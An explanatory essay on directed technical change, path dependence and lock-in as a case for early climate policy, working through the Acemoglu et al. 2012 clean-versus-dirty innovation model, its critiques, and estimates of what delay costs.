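# Directed technical change and path dependence as a case for early climate action, and whether the same logic holds for AI safety research

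## Why the best time to act on climate depends on where new technology comes from

Directed technical change is innovation whose direction, as well as its pace, responds to prices, market size, existing knowledge and policy. Economists developed the idea to explain why inventors economise on some inputs and not others, and later applied it to energy. It bears on whether a government that wants to limit warming should pay for deep cuts in emissions now or wait for technology that makes the cuts cheaper.

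There are respectable arguments for waiting. According to Azar's *The timing of CO2 emissions reductions*, a 1996 paper by Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds claimed that the world could delay cutting emissions, still stabilise carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and pay less than it would for early action. Power plants last for decades, and scrapping them early wastes money. Low-carbon equipment would get cheaper. Later costs also count for less today, by an amount that depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare or consumption. The environmental harm from waiting looked modest too. *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, part of the 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, compares an earlier and a later route to the same concentration of carbon dioxide. By 2100 they differ by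 up to 0.2°C in global temperature and 4 centimetres in sea level.

An invented example shows how strong the case for waiting can be. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $100 today, and that this cost falls by 3% a year whatever anyone does. In twenty years it will be $54, which $25 invested now at a 4% return will cover. A government that invests the $100 and waits can therefore cut four tonnes instead of one, though this ignores the harm that the emissions do in the meantime.

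Most of the dispute is about whether the cost falls "whatever anyone does". That assumption treats technical change as exogenous, meaning that it arrives from outside the model on a fixed schedule. If the cost falls only because companies research and build low-carbon equipment, and they do that only when somebody will pay for it, then waiting twenty years may leave the cost close to $100. Economists call this kind of progress endogenous, because it results from decisions that the model describes.

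The first climate assessments assumed that technology improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of policy or prices, according to Goulder and Mathai's *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*. The 1994 version of William Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known model linking the economy to the climate, made this assumption. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports that the best policy in such models is a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne emitted, that rises gradually. In a 2002 model, Nordhaus added research as a stock that grows with spending, much as a stock of machines grows with investment.

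When technological progress responds to policy, the best time to cut emissions changes, but not always to an earlier date. Goulder and Mathai show that induced progress lowers the best carbon tax at every point in time. The IPCC notes that if the progress comes from laboratories, the best time for emission cuts moves later, because research done now makes future cuts cheap. If it comes from producing and installing equipment (learning by doing), cuts made today also add experience, and the best time for cuts can move earlier or later. Goulder's report for the Pew Center, a US research group, *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, finds that the models differ on timing but all include some immediate cuts to start technological change.

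So endogenous progress alone makes only a mild case for acting early. The case is stronger if, without policy intervention, research keeps going to fossil technology and each year of this makes it harder to redirect research to clean technology.

### What steers research

In this literature, clean technology supplies energy or transport without carbon emissions, and dirty technology supplies it using fossil fuels. Each has a knowledge stock, the accumulated results of past research, which new research in that field builds on. The technology gap is the productivity of dirty technology divided by that of clean technology.

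How strongly clean and dirty energy compete depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much users shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Suppose clean energy becomes 10% cheaper relative to dirty energy. With an elasticity of 3, its relative use rises by 37% and relative spending on it rises by about 23%. With an elasticity of 0.5, relative use rises by only 5%, so relative spending falls by 5%. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. This matters to inventors because spending determines the size of their market. When two inputs are substitutes, the one that gets cheaper gains a bigger market, which attracts the next round of research.

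Dechezleprêtre and Hémous trace this reasoning to John Hicks, who suggested in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so scarce labour leads to labour-saving machines. In 1964, Charles Kennedy tied the direction of innovation to each input's share of costs. Growth theorists in the early 1990s modelled invention as paid work that responds to profit, but most of their models had only one kind of invention, so there was no direction to choose. Daron Acemoglu's papers of 1998 and 2002 gave inventors a choice between technology for skilled and for less-skilled workers, and this became the standard framework. In it, a scarce input has a high price, which rewards inventions that use it, while a plentiful input offers inventors more users. If the inputs are close enough substitutes, the second effect is stronger and inventors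 favour the plentiful input.

Environmental economists were late to adopt the framework of directed technical change. Around 2000, several of them measured how energy prices affect invention, but their policy models either left out the benefits that one inventor's work brings to others or added them by rule of thumb. Sjak Smulders and Michiel de Nooij applied the framework to energy in 2003, treating energy as a complement to other inputs. In 2012, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and Hémous introduced the version in which clean and dirty energy are substitutes. Most of the modern case for early action derives from that version.

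If research follows the market, it is misdirected here for two separate reasons. The first is unpriced pollution. The price of coal or petrol leaves out the damage to the climate and to the lungs of people nearby, so fossil energy is too cheap and too little clean equipment is sold. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, stress that this also reduces research, because a company that expects a small market for clean equipment cuts its research years before it has anything to sell. A carbon tax corrects the price by adding the cost of the damage.

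The other reason is that knowledge benefits later inventors who never paid for it. A firm that finds a better catalyst for making hydrogen pays for the whole search. Its competitors read the patent, design alternatives that don't infringe it, and use what they learned in their next project. Dugoua and Moscona cite Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, who studied US Department of Energy research grants to small businesses and estimated that each patent by a funded firm led to about three more by others. The usual remedy is a research subsidy, which is public money that raises the return to research in a chosen field.

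Fossil research also benefits later inventors, so this failure alone would justify supporting research of every kind. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain why clean research should get more support. If the energy transition is going to happen, a better gas plant yields most of its benefit soon, while there is still a market for gas. Much of the value of a better solar panel lies in the improved panels that others will develop from it. Its inventor collects little of that value, and a carbon tax doesn't pay for it either.

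### Path dependence, lock-in and the keyboard

A process is path dependent if its later course depends on its earlier steps as well as on present conditions. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines this precisely for processes that involve chance. Path-dependent processes are non-ergodic, meaning that the long-run probability of each outcome depends on the path the process took. In an ergodic process, the long-run probabilities are the same wherever the process began.

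An urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball illustrates the difference. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the share of red balls barely changes, but it could have settled anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending mostly on the first few draws. By contrast, a coin tossed thousands of times comes up heads about half the time, whatever the first few tosses were. The urn is path-dependent but not locked in, because it always contains both colours. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which an incumbent technology keeps its lead unless something outside the market displaces it.

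*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how a market can get from one condition to the other. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and make a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half lean towards A and half towards B. In the version of the article's numbers in *Path Dependence* (Puffert), a buyer who leans towards A gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody has bought either, and a buyer who leans towards B gets the reverse. Each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers, because people learn from using it.

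At first everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead or deficit moves at random, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. Eventually one technology leads by more than 20 buyers, and then even people who lean towards the other one choose it. Say that 45 people have bought A and 24 have bought B, and the next buyer leans towards B. B offers 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 and A offers 8 + 4.5 = 12.5, so the buyer takes A. That lengthens A's lead, so everyone afterwards takes A too. The two technologies start with equal chances, but if the first five buyers all happen to lean towards A, its chance of ending up with the whole market is already 62%.

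In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) concluded that small taxes or subsidies stop being effective after lock-in. A subsidy just above 0.1 per purchase would bring B's natural customers back when A is 21 ahead, but it would have to exceed 8 when A is 100 ahead.

Neither technology is better in that example, but Arthur also tried a case where one is. The first buyer would get 10 from A or 4 from B. Each purchase of A raises its payoff to later buyers by 0.1, while each purchase of B raises its payoff by 0.3. Each buyer in turn gets more from A, so nobody buys B. After a hundred buyers the payoffs total 1,495, but they would have totaled 1,885 if everyone had bought B.

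In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object, roughly, that someone would notice B's long-run advantage. A company that owned B and could foresee the payoffs would sell below cost to the early buyers and earn the money back later. On Arthur's numbers, it would need to spend only about 63 to win the first twenty buyers, after which B is as attractive as A and improving faster. The cost grows with delay, reaching about 207 if fifty people have already bought A. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that durable choices shape later ones, and that people sometimes regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. They count the result as a market failure only when a better course was known and feasible and people still missed it, which they doubt is common.

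Much of the debate has been about typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop its typebars jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars, and some had a keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to write over 70% of English words. QWERTY still became the standard. When touch typing arrived late in that decade, it was taught on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Since refitting a machine cost less than retraining a person, other manufacturers adopted QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy trials from the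 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Puffert reports that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give it an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Their account of how QWERTY won is less convincing, because they argued that typewriter makers could have taught customers other layouts but gave no evidence that the makers did. QWERTY may well owe its position to history, but the loss from it looks small. In his 2000 paper, David replied that inefficiency had never been his main interest and that a path-dependent process need not involve a market failure.

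That reply cannot defend the climate argument, which depends on there being an avoidable loss. But the climate argument is still stronger than the keyboard story. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires an owner who can recover early losses from later buyers, and nobody owns clean energy in that sense. Foresight does little for a company that sells early solar panels at a loss, because it cannot charge the rivals who later improve on them, and its customers save no money by avoiding climate damage that nobody was charging them for.

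### Knowledge, power plants and habit

Several things besides research, reviewed by Dugoua and Moscona, keep an economy on fossil fuels, and they do not all support the same conclusion about timing. A coal plant can run for 40 to 60 years, and closing it early means writing off money already spent. Habits also last. Americans who faced high petrol prices in their teens still drive less decades later, and Indian households given improved cooking stoves often went back to the old ones. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, add that car buyers copy one another and can only choose from what the industry already mass-produces, so popular types stay popular. Fossil fuel companies also lobby to keep the rules that suit them.

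Path dependence in research comes instead from accumulated knowledge. Someone who has spent ten years on combustion engines would lose the benefit of much of that work by moving to batteries, and can get results faster by improving engines. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. Research does not wear out on a schedule, and each addition to it helps with the next. Even a government with the money to buy out a coal plant immediately could not buy twenty missing years of battery research the same way.

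Wigley and his colleagues said that the power plants already running are a reason to go slowly, but there is also reason to hurry before new ones are built. David's QWERTY example is about compatibility between keyboards and trained typists, and involves hardly any research. Even if David is completely right about QWERTY, we would need separate evidence on whether inventors keep working in the areas where they worked before.

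### The argument in steps

The directed technical change argument for early action rests on path dependence in knowledge and assumes that fossil technology starts ahead. It runs as follows.

1. Research builds on its own field's past. An engineer who improves a gas turbine starts from the best turbine there is, so the same ingenuity produces a better machine in the field that has already advanced further.

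2. Clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. Customers go to whichever is cheaper, and research follows their money. If the two were complements, progress in fossil technology would raise the reward for clean research, and the gap would tend to close without help.

3. Little fossil knowledge transfers to clean research. Economists call such transfers cross-technology spillovers. Strong ones would let better engines and turbines pull clean technology up behind them, and the gap could settle at a stable level.

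4. Therefore delay widens the technology gap and raises the cost of a later switch. Policy has to push for longer before clean technology can compete unaided, and during that time, as Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out, the economy grows slowly, because its researchers are improving the less productive of the two technologies. If each field advances equally fast when researchers work in it, a year's delay puts off the date of parity by two years: the year lost, and another spent matching what fossil research achieved in it.

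## The standard model of clean and dirty innovation

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) uses a small model of a whole economy to calculate how strongly the market favours fossil research and how big a push would redirect it, which the verbal argument doesn't settle. Much of the later work extends this model or disputes one of its assumptions.

### Two inputs and a fixed number of scientists

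People in the model consume a single final good, Y. Producers make it from a clean input, Y_c, and a dirty input, Y_d:

Y = [Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution. If it were infinite, the formula would reduce to addition, and a unit of solar power would replace a unit of coal power exactly. When ε is above 1 but finite, a mixture of the two inputs yields more output than the same total amount of either one alone, so producers keep buying some of the more expensive one.

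Workers in each sector make its input with machines that only that sector uses, such as wind turbines or gas turbines. A sector's output depends on how many workers it has (L), how many machines they use, and the average quality of those machines (A). The parameter α (alpha) is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. The total number of workers is fixed, so the clean sector can gain workers only from the dirty sector.

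The number of scientists is fixed too. At the start of each period, which lasts five years in the numerical version, every scientist chooses a sector and then works on one of its machines, drawn at random. With probability η (eta) the scientist succeeds and raises the machine's quality by a proportion γ (gamma). Average productivity in a sector therefore follows

A_t = (1 + γηs) × A_(t−1)

where s is the share of all scientists who work there and A_(t−1) is the sector's productivity one period earlier. Acemoglu and colleagues set γ to 1, so that a success doubles a machine's quality, and η to 2% a year. If every scientist works on dirty technology, 2% of dirty machines double in quality each year and average dirty productivity grows by 2%. Clean productivity stands still, because s is zero there.

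Each field builds on its own past because the formula multiplies A_(t−1). A success adds 1 to a machine of quality 1 and 2.5 to a machine of quality 2.5. The equation for clean productivity has no term for dirty knowledge, so fossil research does not help clean research in the model. Other economists have relaxed that assumption.

The last part of the model is environmental quality, which falls with each unit of the dirty input. Nature restores a fixed proportion of whatever quality remains, so if quality reaches zero it never recovers. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster, and in their numerical version it happens at 6°C of warming. Dirty production above a certain level would use up even a pristine environment within one period, so disaster follows if dirty output grows forever.

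### What a scientist earns in each sector

A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period and sells the improved machine at a monopoly price. Before choosing a sector, the scientist compares the expected profit from clean research, Π_c, with that from dirty research, Π_d. The ratio between them is

Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The first term compares the chances of success, which Acemoglu and colleagues set equal in their numerical work, so it drops out. The next term is the price effect, where p_c and p_d are the prices of the two inputs. A machine is worth more if it makes something expensive. With α at one third, the exponent is 1.5, so a 10% higher price raises profit by about 15%. L_c/L_d is the market size effect, because a sector with more workers has more users for its machines. A_c/A_d is the direct productivity effect, which comes from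 building on earlier machines.

The price effect favours whichever technology is behind. Workers move between sectors until wages are equal, and a sector with poor machines can only match the other's wage if its product sells for more. The relative price works out as

p_c/p_d = (A_c/A_d)^−(1−α)

Putting this into the profit ratio gives a neat result. Raised to the power 1/(1−α), the relative price becomes A_d/A_c, which exactly cancels the direct productivity effect. (This ignores whatever the scientists achieve during the current period, which turns out to matter later.) Only the market size effect remains:

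Π_c/Π_d = L_c/L_d = (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

The outcome depends on whether ε is above or below 1. If the inputs are substitutes (ε > 1), the sector with better machines also has more workers. The market size and direct productivity effects together outweigh the price effect, so research is more profitable in the sector that is already ahead. If the inputs are complements (ε < 1), the exponent is negative, and research is more profitable in the sector that is behind.

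Dechezleprêtre and Hémous derive the same ratio in a form that is easier to remember. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the relative profit from research equals the relative revenue of the two sectors.

### A worked example

Acemoglu and colleagues set their model's starting point using world supplies of fossil and non-fossil energy in 2002 to 2006. Nobody observes the technology gap directly, but it can be inferred from the ratio of clean to dirty output, which in the model equals (A_c/A_d)^(ε(1−α)), where A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology and ε is the elasticity of substitution. If clean output is 0.16 times dirty output, clean energy is about 14% of the total. With α at one third and an elasticity of 3, the exponent is 2, so A_c/A_d is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4, and dirty technology is 2.5 times as productive as clean. With an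 elasticity of 10, the exponent is 6.67, and the same output ratio implies that dirty technology is only 1.32 times as productive.

| | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| Price of clean energy relative to dirty | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| Price effect | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| Market size effect | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Direct productivity effect | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Profit from clean research relative to dirty | 0.29 | 0.19 |
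| Subsidy that makes them equal | 239% | 420% |

With an elasticity of 3, the clean sector sells 0.16 times as much as the dirty sector at 1.84 times the price, so its revenue is 0.29 times as large and clean research earns 71% less than dirty research. A research subsidy would have to raise clean inventors' profits by 239% to close the gap, since 0.29 × 3.39 ≈ 1. With an elasticity of 10, clean research earns 81% less, and the required subsidy is 420%.

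A smaller technology gap goes with a bigger subsidy when customers switch easily, because even a 20% price disadvantage then loses clean energy most of its market, and inventors care about the size of the market. The handicap also disappears sooner when switching is easy. If all scientists move to clean research and clean productivity grows by 2% a year, it catches up with dirty productivity in about 46 years from a gap of 2.5 and in about 14 years from a gap of 1.32.

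Without a subsidy, all scientists work on dirty technology and clean technology's handicap grows. After ten years, clean research would earn 23% of what dirty research earns if the elasticity is 3, down from 29%, and 6% if the elasticity is 10, down from 19%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the inputs are substitutes and clean technology starts far enough behind, research stays in the dirty sector forever. Dirty output then grows without limit, and the economy always reaches the disaster. In the model, this lock-in happens without any mistake by inventors or customers.

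### When a temporary push is enough

Once clean technology is far enough ahead, the same mechanism works in its favour. Scientists stay in clean research after the subsidy ends because it now has the larger market. Whether this prevents a disaster depends on dirty output, which might still grow with the economy even though dirty machines have stopped improving.

In the long run, dirty output grows in proportion to clean productivity, A_c, raised to the power α + (1−α)(1−ε). This exponent is zero when ε equals 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 if α is one third. Acemoglu and colleagues call the inputs strong substitutes when ε is at or above that value. With the same α and an ε of 3, the exponent is −1, so every doubling of clean productivity eventually halves dirty output. A temporary research subsidy is then enough to prevent the disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition to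 survive while clean technology catches up.

With an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes, and redirecting research is not enough to stop dirty output from growing. Progress in clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and dirty machines are made from the final good, so the dirty sector expands even though its technology has stopped improving. With an elasticity of 1.25, dirty output would grow by about 0.33% a year while clean productivity grows by 2%. Dirty output would take about two centuries to double, but it would keep growing indefinitely. So some policy that holds down dirty production, such as a carbon tax, has to be permanent.

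The boundary at 1.5 determines only whether dirty output falls in the long run. With an elasticity of 1.6, it eventually falls by about 0.13% a year, a rate at which it would take some five centuries to halve. For a government concerned with the next hundred years, whether the elasticity is just above or just below 1.5 matters much less than whether it is 1.6 or 3. Economists dispute the elasticity's real value.

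If the inputs are complements, the outlook is worse, even though research shifts to the lagging technology without a subsidy. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a technology gap of 2.5, clean research earns 36% more than dirty research, so scientists work on clean technology until it catches up. They then divide between the sectors. If success is equally likely in both, half work in each and both technologies improve by about 1% a year. A temporary subsidy doesn't change this long-run division. Final output can't keep growing unless both inputs grow, so lasting economic growth increases dirty production and eventually causes the disaster, which can be avoided only by stopping growth.

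Acemoglu and colleagues give these conclusions labels they describe as colourful and somewhat oversimplified. They liken the need for permanent intervention to the position of Nicholas Stern, the British economist who led a 2006 government review of climate economics, and call the need to stop growth the "Greenpeace" answer. They consider it realistic to treat clean and fossil energy as strong substitutes, since customers get much the same service from either once producers can store and transport clean energy.

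These results would change under different assumptions. If dirty production uses a resource that runs out, the rising cost of extraction shrinks the dirty market, and research can eventually move to clean technology without any policy. That may apply to oil, but Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that coal will run short soon. They also tried a version in which green research only reduces the pollution from existing machines, as a filter on a chimney does. In that case the subsidy has to be permanent and lowers long-run growth, because the research never produces a replacement for the dirty machines.

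The model's results also depend on scientists responding to profit. This makes the market outcome worse, but it is also why a temporary policy can work. If scientists divided themselves between sectors at random, dirty technology would improve more slowly and the disaster would come later, but no temporary policy could prevent it, and a carbon tax would have to keep rising forever.

### Why a carbon tax and a research subsidy

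Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a government seeking the highest possible welfare over time would use a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean research, and a subsidy for buying machines of every kind. The machine subsidy offsets the monopoly prices that patent holders charge and has nothing to do with the climate.

The carbon tax equals the harm that one more unit of the dirty input does to the environment in every later period, discounted to the present and expressed as a share of the input's price. The research subsidy, q, and the carbon tax, τ (tau), both change the relative profit from clean research, which they multiply by

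(1 + q) × (1 + τ)^ε

A high enough carbon tax could therefore redirect research with no subsidy. In the worked example, the tax would need to be about 50% if the elasticity is 3, since 1.5 cubed is about 3.4, and 18% if the elasticity is 10. These rates are much lower than the subsidies of 239% and 420%, but the percentages don't measure the cost to the economy. The tax changes what everyone produces and buys today, when clean technology is still poor, whereas the subsidy only changes what scientists work on.

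If a carbon tax is set higher than the damage from emissions justifies in order to redirect research, people give up too much consumption now. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government without a research subsidy would start with a carbon tax 40 times higher than a government with one. Without the subsidy, welfare falls by the equivalent of 1.66% of consumption. With both the tax and the subsidy, the tax stays very low and soon ends, and the clean sector supplies 90% of inputs within 30 years. The tax is far more important when the elasticity is low. At an elasticity of 3 and the same discount rate, the best carbon tax rises for more than 185 years even with a research subsidy.

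The model understates the cost of subsidies, though. It assumes that the government never backs the wrong project and funds subsidies with a tax that doesn't discourage work or investment. It also fixes the number of scientists, so subsidies can't waste money by bidding up research budgets without producing more research. In the model, the main drawback of subsidies is slow growth while clean technology catches up.

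Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the carbon tax handles the damage from current emissions and the research subsidy handles the damage from future emissions. Greaker and Heggedal (2012) dispute this in *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change*. They answer that, on the usual view in economics, a carbon tax that people expect to continue covers both, and a research subsidy is meant to correct a different market failure, which is that inventors aren't paid for the benefit their work brings to later inventors.

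Greaker and Heggedal mainly criticize the length of patents in the 2012 model. A patent there lasts for one period, or five years, while the legal term in most countries is at least twenty. An inventor who earns nothing after year five has no reason to care about the carbon tax in year ten. Greaker and Heggedal instead let inventors keep earning until someone else improves on their machine. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best carbon tax then moves every scientist to clean research from the start, and no subsidy is needed, because inventors expect the tax to rise, which makes a clean patent more valuable today.

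With an elasticity of 3, however, the subsidy was needed again, because clean technology starts much further behind and the expected taxes were not enough to make up for it. Greaker and Heggedal think the high elasticity is more likely because electric cars and wind power provide nearly the same services as what they replace. They also warn that their no-subsidy result is not general, and write that they would be surprised if research subsidies had no role in a more realistic model.

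This is partly because clean inventors are more likely to lose their income to a rival. If all scientists work on clean technology, a clean patent has roughly a 10% chance of being superseded in each five-year period, while a dirty patent has none because nobody is working on dirty technology. So the private reward falls further short of the social value in clean research than in dirty research.

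Dechezleprêtre and Hémous go further and suppose that patents last forever, with each later inventor paying royalties to the earlier one. The subsidy is still needed, because the inventor's income in any later year depends on how good the machine was when it was invented, while society's benefit depends on how good it has become after others have built on it. If clean productivity grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so a clean inventor collects about half of the benefit in the thirty-fifth year. A dirty inventor would collect all of it, because nobody has improved dirty machines in the meantime.

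This reply depends on research being cumulative. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous note that if inventors created entirely new products instead of improving old ones, permanent patents and a carbon tax could be enough. Long patents therefore weaken the case for a subsidy, and in some settings eliminate it, but its basis remains as long as clean researchers learn from one another's work.

Greaker and Heggedal later moved some way towards the view they had criticised. *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change* (Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl, 2018) lets future carbon taxes influence research and assumes that each additional scientist in a field achieves less than the one before. It concludes that governments should give priority to clean research. This is because once most researchers work on clean technology, the benefits that inventors create for later inventors without being paid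 for them are concentrated there, as is the risk of losing a patent to a rival.

A newer, more detailed model also supports using a second instrument. In *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain*, Aghion, Barrage and colleagues (2025) modelled the use of hydrogen in trucking, aviation and other heavy transport, where several industries have to change together. They found that the economy can get stuck with emissions far above the best level even when a carbon tax fully reflects the damage. Part of the obstacle is coordination between industries, which the 2012 model leaves out.

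### More than one possible outcome

The 2012 model has its own coordination problem among scientists. The subsidies in the table are based on how the two technologies compare at the start of a period, and leave out the progress scientists make during it. If all scientists choose clean research, clean machines are about 10% better by the end of the five-year period, which enlarges the clean market within that period and makes every clean patent more valuable. When ε is above (2−α)/(1−α), or 2.5 if α is one third, a sector's relative profit rises with the number of scientists who choose it.

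With an elasticity of 10, this makes a large difference. In the worked example, clean research earns 31% of what dirty research earns if everybody is doing clean research, but only 12% if everybody is doing dirty research. A subsidy of 223% is enough to keep scientists in clean research once all of them are there, but it takes 738% to persuade a single scientist to move while all the others stay in dirty research. At any subsidy between these figures, both outcomes are stable, because nobody wants to leave the type of research that everyone else is doing.

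In a third equilibrium in this range, scientists divide between the sectors so that research in both is equally profitable. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that this equilibrium is unstable. If one scientist moves from dirty to clean research, clean research becomes more profitable and others follow. On the example's numbers, raising the subsidy from 400% to 500% would also lower rather than raise the share of scientists in clean research in this equilibrium, from 54% to 35%. Wiskich concludes that this equilibrium shouldn't count as a prediction of what would happen.

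Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix that several equilibria can exist, but Wiskich objects that they give no rule for choosing among them. They use the lenient condition (a 223% subsidy in this example) to calculate the best policy with both instruments, and the strict one (738%) to calculate what happens with a carbon tax alone. Wiskich treats the lenient condition as a lower bound and at first rejected the strict one as exaggerated. As an upper bound, Wiskich proposes the subsidy at which scientists, or their employers, would prefer the clean outcome if they could all agree where to go. Here that is 279%, a quarter more than the lower bound, which is the same margin Wiskich reports for the original simulations. The choice hardly matters with an elasticity of 3, because all three figures then lie between 229% and 250%.

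In a later version of the comment, included in *Essays on modelling the economics of energy and the climate*, Wiskich treats the strict condition more favourably, accepting that it could apply for a time if all research has been dirty until now and scientists don't expect their colleagues to move. That seems a fair description of how a transition would begin. It also suggests that a government would need a smaller subsidy if it convinced scientists that the whole field was about to change than if it had to persuade them individually.

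The choice matters most for the claim that using a carbon tax alone causes a large loss. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1%, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the loss from omitting the research subsidy at 1.02% of consumption. Wiskich gets 0.54% if scientists coordinate and 0.22% under the lenient condition. Wiskich also found an apparent programming error behind the 2012 paper's highest figure, 3.15% for an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 1.5%, and corrected it to 1.48%. These are all still losses, so using both instruments remains better than using the tax alone. But the loss is smaller than the 2012 paper suggests, and it could be very small at a high elasticity.

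A government that could use only a carbon tax or a research subsidy might do better with the tax. The 2012 model includes only clean and dirty production, so a tax on dirty inputs disturbs the whole economy. In another chapter of the same work, Wiskich adds a large non-energy sector, so the tax does less harm to the economy as a whole. Relying only on a research subsidy then causes 3.3 times the welfare loss of relying only on a carbon tax. If the government adopts the best combination of both in 2050, the ratio falls to 1.9, because the subsidy is most useful in the early decades, before clean technology can attract researchers without it.

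## What delay costs, and whether the case is for early research or early emission cuts

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the cost of delay by the slow growth that follows a switch to clean research. They count the periods the economy then needs to match the growth that dirty research would have produced in one period.

### How many years of slow growth

In the 2012 model, with no taxes in place, total output for given technologies is

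Y = (A_c^n + A_d^n)^(1/n), where n = (1−α)(ε−1)

The exponent n is the same one that determines the relative profit from clean research. If scientists stay in dirty research for one more period, A_d grows by a factor g. If they switch, A_c grows by g in every period and A_d stands still. Setting the two outputs equal and solving for the number of periods gives

T = ln[1 + (g^n − 1) × (A_d/A_c)^n] / (n × ln g)

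rounded up to a whole number.

With yearly progress of 2%, an elasticity of 3, α of one third and a starting gap of 2.5, n is 1.33, and 2.5 raised to that power is 3.39. Since 1.02 to the same power is 1.0268, the term in square brackets is 1 + 0.0268 × 3.39, or 1.091. Dividing its logarithm, 0.087, by n × ln 1.02, which is 0.0264, gives 3.3. Rounded up to whole years, the redirected economy needs four years to achieve one year's normal growth.

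Most of that comes from clean technology's small share of the market. Clean energy earns 23% of revenue at this gap, so a 2% improvement in clean technology raises total output by less than 0.5%. The same improvement in dirty technology raises it by about 1.5%. Each year of delay shrinks the clean share further.

| Policy starts | Technology gap | Clean share of revenue | Years needed to match one year's growth | Years of clean research before it is ahead |
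|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.5 | 23% | 4 | 47 |
| In 20 years | 3.7 | 15% | 6 | 67 |
| In 50 years | 6.7 | 7% | 12 | 97 |

The last column rises by one year for each year of delay. Clean technology takes the lead in year 47 if a government starts now, and in year 87 if it starts in 20 years.

Delay does more damage when customers switch easily between the two kinds of energy. With the same starting gap of 2.5, raising the elasticity of substitution to 10 increases the measure from 4 years to 30, because nearly everyone buys the better technology and progress in the worse one adds little to output until it has almost caught up. A high elasticity also implies a smaller starting gap, of about 1.32, so the comparison is less extreme in practice. With that smaller gap, the measure is 5 years with no delay, 18 after a 20-year delay and 47 after a 50-year delay.

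The measure covers only the first year's growth, so it understates the output lost by switching. Growth stays below normal for decades after research is redirected. With an elasticity of 3, output is about 37% lower when clean technology catches up with dirty technology than it would have been with continued dirty research, ignoring any harm from warming. Because the losses come before the benefits, the value of acting now depends heavily on how much weight the future receives.

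### The loss in welfare

To include the benefits, Acemoglu and colleagues kept the carbon tax and the clean research subsidy at zero for ten, twenty or thirty years, then let the government follow the best policy. They compared the result with an immediate start and expressed the loss as the same percentage cut in consumption in every period.

| Delay | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
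|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

The loss from a ten-year delay ranges from 8.5% of consumption to almost nothing. The discount rate accounts for most of this range. Welfare a century from now counts for 90% as much as welfare today at the lower rate, which Stern used, and 23% as much at the higher rate, which Nordhaus used. The discount rate matters so much because the loss from delay is permanent. If clean research starts ten years late, clean productivity is 18% lower at every later date, and the economy eventually runs mainly on clean technology. In return, growth is somewhat faster in the first few decades.

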